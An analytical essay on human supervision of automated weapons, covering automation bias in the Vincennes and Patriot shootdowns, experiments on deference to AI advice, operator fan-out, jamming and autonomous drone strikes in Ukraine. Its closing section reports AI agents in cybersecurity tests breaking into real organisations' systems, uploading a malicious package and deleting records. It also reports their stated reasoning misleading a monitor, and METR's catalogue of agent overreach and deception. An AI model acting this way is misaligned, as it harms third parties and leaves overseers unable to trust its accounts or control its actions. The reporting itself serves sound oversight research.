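*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known account of the problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a process plant, that means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong. The operator still has to do the hardest part of the old job, but without the practice that the routine part provided.

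A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone who has only been watching tends to overshoot and correct, and then can't tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of the last correction. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to step in at once must act with little knowledge of what the plant has been doing.

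Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a human operator. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, then asks the operator to make sure that it decides correctly. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

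Her description fits an air-defence crew well, because the crew keeps long, quiet watches and then has to decide within seconds. An officer who approves a list of strikes is busy rather than bored, so the half-hour limit hardly applies, but the officer still has to check a machine that has processed far more data than any person could.

Automation bias is relying too readily on a machine. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failure, rejecting a machine's good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

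### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

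The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of its guns was not working. The Airbus took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, flew towards the ship and didn't answer its warnings. Early in the flight, an operator picked up an identification signal that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The Airbus wasn't sending that signal. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the equipment to the airfield's range and had to move the setting by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 identification.

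Then the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the reports on without looking at his own console, and later said he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the most reasonable explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever doesn't fit.

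The ship's crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because so much else pointed to an attack and so little time was left. He added that without the F-14 label the crew would still have classified the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, automating the decision might not have saved the airliner, because a machine using the same rule would also have treated it as hostile.

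Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but the crew misidentified the aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was still a matter for human judgment. The inquiry doesn't support accounts in which the crew overruled a machine that had recognised an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives such an account and treats it as a case of algorithm aversion.

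Crowe wanted the large shared screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and designers to separate crucial information from the rest. The case also shows why data tapes are valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

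### The Patriot

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with errors by the weapon system. One battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars like the battery's own. The battery also received no reply when it queried the aircraft's identification equipment. A British inquiry published in 2004 found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They believed the classification and fired. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

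*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidental Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to both human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and an organisation used to relying on automatic settings failed to catch it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns.

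Vigilance alone would do little when the screen shows a missile. To doubt the display, the crew needed either another source of information, such as a good link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were, or knowledge of what the software tended to mistake for a missile.

The two cases suggest almost opposite training. The Vincennes crew might have spared the Airbus if they had relied more on their displays, while the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had relied less on theirs. The Vincennes case supports clearer displays and a second person who looks at the data instead of repeating a colleague's report. The Patriot case supports better classification software and crews who know its weaknesses. Neither case supports simply adding a person, since people in both crews could already have held their fire.

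*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines both cases, along with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran shot down in 2020. It also catalogues automated features in air-defence systems. As their title suggests, Bode and Watts doubt that the operator's role in such systems still amounts to meaningful control, and they look for the causes in how people and machines work together. Their study weakens the case for citing air defence as proof that a human on the loop is enough. But a collection of disasters can't establish how often supervision fails, because there is usually no inquiry when an operator correctly holds fire.

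### Experiments on operators' judgment

In experiments, researchers can count successes as well as failures. An early experiment concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a version of the cruise missile that operators would be able to redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half, then had them choose which missile to send to a new target using printed mock-ups of a display. One version showed only the data, while the other also marked recommended solutions.

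The experiment showed that more automation doesn't necessarily improve performance and may lead to automation bias. The designers therefore automated the choice of missile as little as possible. (Cummings is the engineer who later argued for certifying weapons instead of relying on human control.) However, the experiment tested students using paper sketches rather than a ship's crew, and choosing a missile is a different task from deciding whether a target is lawful.

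Horowitz and Kahn tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as its tail shape. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Overall, people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

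People who knew almost nothing about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice better than bias.

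People deferred to the machine far more often in an experiment about killing. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

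People reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases when the robot disagreed. The accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, barely above chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

This result is striking, but it is weak evidence of how often a targeting officer would defer. Holbrook and colleagues state that they weren't modelling real military procedures. The participants had only a blurred memory to go on, their average confidence was about 55%, and nobody told them that the advice was random. So it was fairly sensible for them to defer to a partner that seemed competent.

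### Trials with cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those trials include many in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

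This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. Cadets also changed their answers less often whoever advised them, so part of the result may reflect a general reluctance to change their minds. The test also couldn't detect the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a danger because the machine raises no alarm.

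Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which seems too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier trials should have included advice. The analysis has 516 trials, so it appears to include those in which the AI only confirmed a cadet's correct answer and the cadet had nothing to reject.

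*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from a robot with moral advice from a human. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, which here meant accepting more civilian deaths, 49% of the cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer.

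Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again when the same assistant recommended protecting civilians. The dilemma had no correct answer, so this is evidence that the assistant influenced the cadets, not that they made mistakes. It suggests that a human adviser can sway an officer's judgment about as easily as a machine can, so a second officer may not keep the first one independent of the software.

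The large difference between Holbrook's results and those from West Point is probably due partly to what people could check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, and the people and tasks also differed. Still, the contrast fits the Patriot case, in which the crew had little besides the machine's own classification.

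### Target approval in recent wars

The wars in Gaza and Iran could provide better evidence than any laboratory, but armies disclose little about how their staff approve targets.

Militaries are known to use AI to find or recommend targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, Israel has used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sources and help identify targets. Before 2026, an American corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, but those times don't measure how long the commanders spent on each decision.

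The claims about time per target are much less certain. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about twenty seconds on each of Lavender's targets, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, call the accounts of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. None of these accounts is based on published approval logs.

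If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility lies further up the chain of command. An analyst who approves a doubtful target because the rules permit that degree of doubt isn't showing automation bias. Training the analyst to be more sceptical would change little, so the remedy would be to make the rules stricter.

The time staff spend on each target is weak evidence of how well they review it. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a file that another analyst has spent a day on, but it is far too little if nobody else has looked. Better evidence would be how often staff reject the program's recommendations and how many of the targets they approve turn out to be wrong. Both figures are necessary, because a rejection rate of 1% could mean either that the program is very good or that staff are approving whatever it produces.

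### Remedies

Research outside the military gives some support to Holland Michel's proposal for an interface that makes the user check another source. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to think critically and verify a program's output independently. Explanations have a worse record. Those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

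Forced checks also add to operators' work. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide may have no time for an extra step. None of the experiments described here measured how many wrongful strikes a forced check would prevent.

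The best available measure of training's effect is the difference between the cadets' 8.3% and the public's 18.2%. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so some of that difference may have existed before they arrived. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and can't do. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, those standards need to be fairly demanding, because a short introduction to AI might make people more trusting of it.

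Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A targeting team's equivalent of manual control might be to work through some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. This would maintain their skill and show how often they disagree with the software.

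Telling people how thoroughly engineers have tested a system affects their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the label gave no useful information about the advice.

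### A trial of human approval

An army could test whether human approval adds protection by giving serving targeting officers a stream of recommendations that it already knows to be right or wrong. It would randomly assign the officers to different supervision arrangements and compare the results with what the machine would have done alone.

| Arrangement | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
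| The officer approves, seeing only the machine's data | Whether approval by itself catches errors |
| The officer approves, with an independent source and time to use it | How much the extra evidence helps |
| The attack goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it | How much protection is lost when silence counts as consent |
| The officer decides without seeing a recommendation | Whether the recommendation improves or harms judgment |

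In a trial, the machine's errors would have to be about as rare as in real use. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A trial that included many errors to save time would therefore keep the officers unusually alert. The shifts should be long enough for the officers to get bored and tired, and a team playing the enemy should supply decoys.

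This makes the trial large but feasible. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, 5,000 recommendations would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points the proportion that officers catch. At five minutes per recommendation, the reviews would take about 417 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of 50 officers. Each arrangement would need at least that many officers, and probably more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

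The organisers would also have to count the good recommendations that officers reject. Suppose 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and officers catch half of the wrong ones but also refuse 5% of the 980 right ones. Requiring their approval then prevents 10 wrongful attacks and blocks 49 justified ones. Most people would accept that for strikes on buildings in a town, since the officers can usually look again later. But on a ship under missile attack, it would mean that nobody tried to shoot down 49 of the missiles.

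## Speed, numbers and lost communications

A ship's crew could judge every incoming missile correctly and still lose the ship by taking too long. Even a supervisor with perfect judgment needs enough time for each decision, a manageable number of machines and a working link to them. How soon a supervisor reaches these limits depends mostly on what they have to do for each machine. In experiments, the most robots one person could supervise has ranged from one or two to about a hundred.

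### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the engineering term for the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in terms of neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

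Suppose a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of its operator's attention. (These figures are only illustrations.) While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to deal with three others before returning to it, so one person can handle four:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 10 seconds for attention, the result is 60 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

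Even three drones may be too many for one operator. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones that each need attention for 20 seconds out of every 80 keep an operator busy 75% of the time.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them cadets or officers, each direct four simulated drones in an attack on air defences. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software,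 so these percentages are rough.

Other experiments give very different numbers. In a simulated search and rescue, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for robots that couldn't plan and 2.30 for robots that could. Olsen and Wood tested the formula on simulated robots in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in their test levelled off at about eight robots, and adds that some tasks have no such plateau. For a fleet of inspection drones, *FleetScape* (2026) estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds and that taking manual control of one took about 38 seconds. One operator could then handle roughly seven drones if every interaction took that long.

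*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine results from earlier studies on how many vehicles one person could control. The limits ranged from 1 to 12. Operators who had to approve the software's proposals and still did some of the navigating managed four or five. The limit rose to between 8 and 12 when the software could navigate without approval or act unless somebody vetoed it.

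Automating flight can make it easier to keep requiring human approval for attacks. In the study with the highest figure, twelve Tomahawk missiles, a person still approved decisions about the mission. The missiles flew themselves, which left the operator free to think about targets.

### Supervising a swarm

In a US military exercise in 2021, single commanders directed a swarm of 100 ground and air robots through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, started plans the team had prepared, and gave orders such as to watch a building. Software could choose which robots carried out each order. The commander's estimated workload reached the overload level in 3.2% of 12,181 measurements.

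The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but weak evidence that one person can approve its attacks. Only two commanders took part. Enemies and civilians were represented by printed tags that the robots could read easily, so nobody had to tell the two apart in an unclear image.

Fan-out has the same limitation. It counts the machines that keep working, and a weapon that attacks without approval can keep working with hardly any attention from the operator. A high fan-out may just mean that the operator is judging fewer of the attacks.

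A sudden increase in the number of drones can also make them harder to monitor. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to report its colour. Adding two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. The viewers were members of the public doing an artificial task, and in practice software would do most such monitoring. Still, an air-defence crew is likely to face this kind of increase when a raid begins.

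### Sixty-four targets

The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If that step is to approve each shot, and each approval takes 10 seconds, one operator would need nearly 11 minutes to approve one shot at each of 64 drones arriving together.

Whether that is too slow depends on the attackers' speed. If radar detects them 10 kilometres away and they fly at Harpy's top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, they arrive in about 195 seconds. If we ignore the interceptors' flight time, one operator could approve 19 shots in that time, and four operators could approve all 64. Missiles flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour, like the HARM, would arrive in 30 seconds, and approving every shot would take 22 operators. These numbers are also illustrations,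 but it seems an army could keep individual approval against slow drones by adding a few operators.

When it can't add enough people, it has four alternatives:

| Arrangement | Effect with 64 targets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve groups | Eight groups of eight take 80 seconds, at 10 seconds a group | A separate look at each target |
| Approve an area | One decision covers everything that enters the area | Knowledge of what enters later |
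| Veto only | The battery fires at all 64 unless the operator objects | Protection for targets that nobody has time to check |
| Let the machine act | No human time during the attack | Any chance for a person to catch a mistake before the strike |

Approving targets as a group saves time because the operator doesn't examine each one, which would leave only 1.25 seconds per target in this example. Group approval may be acceptable if all eight objects took off from the same enemy base and are flying in formation, but it is dangerous if the software has put an airliner in the group. Approving an area works best where innocent people are unlikely to enter, such as a closed military zone.

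A veto doesn't give the operator more time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto a shot. If 64 such countdowns ran at once, an operator who needs 10 seconds per target could check only one before the battery fired at the rest. With the full minute that the British inquiry described, the operator could check six.

A veto may not help even when one person controls only a few drones. In one study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, people controlling up to four drones performed best and understood the situation best when the software had to wait for their approval.

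### Defending against missiles and attacking people

Letting the machine fire without approval is easiest to justify against missiles, because a delay may kill the defenders, while a mistaken shot at a decoy only wastes an interceptor. To avoid repeating the Patriot's errors, a battery could fire automatically only at objects whose speed and course rule out a crewed aircraft, and wait for human approval before firing at anything else.

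In an attack on people, a mistake kills someone, while a delay usually means only that the target may get away. The attacker also controls the pace. A headquarters that can properly review 20 targets an hour can limit its attacks to that rate, but a ship's crew can't control how many missiles the enemy launches at it. An army that claims it has too many human targets to approve has usually created that problem itself. Soldiers about to be overrun are an exception, because the enemy sets the pace there too.

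### How jamming removes the supervisor

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use. The operator may lose the picture, the drone may stop receiving commands, or both. After that, the only human control left is the instructions the drone received before the link failed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that, for liability too, only the inputs before launch remain relevant once a drone is jammed. Links can also fail without enemy interference. In the 100-robot exercise, robots occasionally lost contact because they needed a clear line of sight to a base station.

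How much a lost link reduces human control depends heavily on when it fails. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes Ukrainian drones that people fly by hand until they are near the target. Software then recognises the object and steers the last stretch. If the pilot has already picked out a particular tank, jamming during that stretch prevents the pilot from calling off the attack, but a human has still chosen the target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) likewise describes Ukrainian drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut them off.

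If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone has to return or choose one itself. Better jammers also force pilots to choose targets from further away. A pilot who has to lock on to a tank from three kilometres instead of 300 metres may still be in the loop, but has a much poorer view of who is standing beside it.

Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming because they have no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But the cable limits where a drone can fly, and it doesn't solve the problem of numbers, since each drone still needs a pilot.

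### The Ukrainian test

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, about a test two years earlier. Its source was Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which summarises the interview, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to find and attack targets on their own. The quadcopters had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

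The details depend on the account of Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and thinks Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Nobody watched the attack as it happened. The later flight could show what the drones had destroyed, but not how they had classified each target or whether they would have avoided hitting a civilian. The drones had been instructed to destroy everything in the area, so they may not have checked for civilians.

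### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, aged 41 and 48 according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Andrew Kramer of the New York Times first reported in August that nobody had been steering the drone.

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. They said operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and that it then chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage and no antennas. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so officials could study the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of target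 it would attack.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs of similar drones that the minicomputer was one of its own. That alone proves little, because the same computer could steer the drone's final approach after a pilot had chosen the target. The missing antennas are better evidence that there was no pilot, and the code is the best evidence that the drone was looking for a type of object. However, Ukrainian officials are the only source for what the code showed.

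This drone's makers had left out the radio link, so no one could supervise it in flight, even without jamming. A pilot might have steered it round the building that it failed to clear. But a link might not have saved anyone, because people had chosen the petrol station as the target, and human approval does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to hit a civilian site. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and propane tanks.

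### Do rivals force each other to drop approval?

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". The argument is that an army whose weapons wait for human approval loses to one whose weapons don't, so it drops the approval requirement to keep up. Neither side can then restore the requirement alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

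Some evidence for this comes from Ukraine. Both armies use drones that can find, follow and destroy a target by themselves, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). Officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kramer adds that drone pilots have become prime targets, which gives armies a reason to do without them even when the communications link works.

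But Ukraine also shows that an army under pressure can keep people involved. The National Guard responded to jamming by protecting the link. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that people still decide whether to attack, and Valle reports that full autonomy is hardly desirable militarily, even if it is technically possible. Ukraine's own rules would explain why nobody repeated the 2024 test, so the lack of a repeat is weak support for one academic's argument to New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones with people in the loop work better.

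How much approval slows an attack depends on whether it is the slowest step. If a drone searches for an hour before it finds a tank, ten seconds for approval adds less than 0.3% to the time. Competition should therefore create the most pressure to remove approval in defence against fast or massed attacks, where removing it is also easiest to justify. In attacks on people, the stronger pressure may come from having many more drones than pilots. None of these reports compares hits, losses and mistakes for similar drones with and without approval, so it remains unproven whether slower weapons can win.

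### Measuring where approval stops working

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) shows how to find the point at which approval comes too late. In its simulation, a swarm detects an intruder but can't start its mission until a supervisor authorises it. The researchers delayed the authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and ran each delay 20 times. The mission started in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds and in none with a delay of 20. The camera saw the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds, and the software discarded each sighting after a set time. Keeping sightings for longer would give the supervisor more time, but the swarm might then act on outdated information.

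An army could run the same test with its own weapons and crews. It would need to measure:

- the time between detecting a target and the last moment when approval is still useful, in the worst raids as well as the average ones
- how many of the machine's errors officers catch when they have 5, 10, 30 or 60 seconds
- how many targets need a decision at once
- how often the link works at the moment of decision, with an opponent trying to jam it

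Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds per target to catch most errors, and 12 targets arrive together and must all be reviewed within 60 seconds. That is 240 seconds of work, so it takes at least four officers. If jamming cuts the link in one attack out of ten, adding officers won't help in that attack.

For attacks on people, the army should also record what happened to targets it failed to approve in time. If its forces usually found them again within a day, approval was still feasible, even though it came too late for the first chance to attack.

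## Whether learned and goal-pursuing systems can be predicted and stopped

When nobody can approve an attack in time, people control the weapon only if they can still stop it or know beforehand what it will do. A welding robot meets both conditions because it has a stop button and repeats stored movements. An advanced weapon may not meet them, partly because its operator may be unable to see why it chose a target (opacity). It may also encounter situations that its testers never tried, or pursue its goal by means that nobody intended.

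### Opacity

A weapon like Harpy follows a rule short enough to write down: dive at any radar whose signal has certain characteristics. A learned classifier instead uses a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, none of which defines a tank. If the tanks in its training pictures nearly always stood in mud, the program may partly be detecting mud, and it would still score well on any test that used similar pictures. An officer who sees a box around a vehicle labeled "tank, 94%" can't tell whether the program responded to the gun barrel or to the mud.

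People can control a machine without seeing how it reaches its decisions, just as commanders can control soldiers without seeing inside their heads. An opaque machine can be safe to use if people have tested it thoroughly in the conditions it will face. It becomes less safe when those conditions change, or when it makes a mistake and nobody can work out whether it will make the same one again. Opacity also weakens the operator's veto, because an operator who can't see the program's reasons depends on outside sources as much as the Patriot crews did.

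### A different battlefield

Take a program that identifies 95% of the tanks it sees and mistakes only 1% of other vehicles for tanks. An army uses it first on a front line, where half the vehicles are tanks, and then in a province behind the front, where hardly any are. (The figures are invented.)

| | Front line | Province behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Tanks among them | 500 | 20 |
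| Tanks correctly identified | 475 | 19 |
| Other vehicles mistaken for tanks | 5 | about 100 |
| Share of strikes that would be wrong | 1% | 84% |

The program is equally accurate in both places, but the province has so many more cars and lorries than tanks that a 1% error rate produces five wrong strikes for every right one. Even an officer who caught 80% of the mistakes and never rejected a real tank would approve about 20 wrong strikes and 19 right ones.

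To keep wrong strikes in the province to one in ten, the program could mistake only about one in 4,700 other vehicles for a tank. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to show it roughly 14,000 vehicles that weren't tanks without it making a single mistake. Confining a weapon to places where real targets are common makes each strike more likely to be right, which is a reason to limit its area even when its information is up to date.

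The error rate has stayed at 1% so far, but it may rise if snow falls, the enemy welds metal cages onto its tanks, or local farmers drive a tractor that was missing from the training pictures. At 3%, the program would misidentify about 300 vehicles in the province, and the increase would not have shown up in the earlier trials. The drones would also make the same mistakes, because they all run the same program. If one mistakes that tractor for a tank, they all will, whereas a hundred soldiers are much less likely to share one misperception.

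### Agents that find their own means

A classifier can misidentify what it sees but doesn't devise plans, whereas a system that pursues a goal through many steps does. Suppose a commander orders such a system to shut down the enemy's radars by dawn and keep its strikes away from a hospital. The system might plan to destroy a distant power station, which would shut down all the radars at once. That strike would obey the order but also cut off the hospital's electricity.

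The best evidence on this problem comes from general-purpose language models working as software agents. They are the most capable goal-pursuing systems that researchers can study in detail, though they are not weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

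One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. To register, it needed an email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that the repository hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

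Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. It deleted records there. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the internet was real. This was partly luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points in the same test.

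Anthropic's investigators then changed the evidence shown to the models to see what would have stopped them. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it did. This is reassuring about the risk of rebellion, but a weapon that pursues only its assigned task can still kill the wrong people while carrying it out.

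The incidents also show that a system's explanation of its actions may be unreliable. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated, because the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September the company withdrew that claim and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. An automatic monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for the same reason, although monitors that directly block actions caught such behaviour reliably. A targeting officer who asks a system to justify a strike could get an equally fluent and misleading answer.

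Other companies' models have behaved in similar ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks passed without one.

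The actions of a group of agents are even harder to reconstruct. METR (2026) investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and found that the agents had set up a message board. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, with some of the activity missing, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A military inquiry into a swarm's mistake might have far less evidence.

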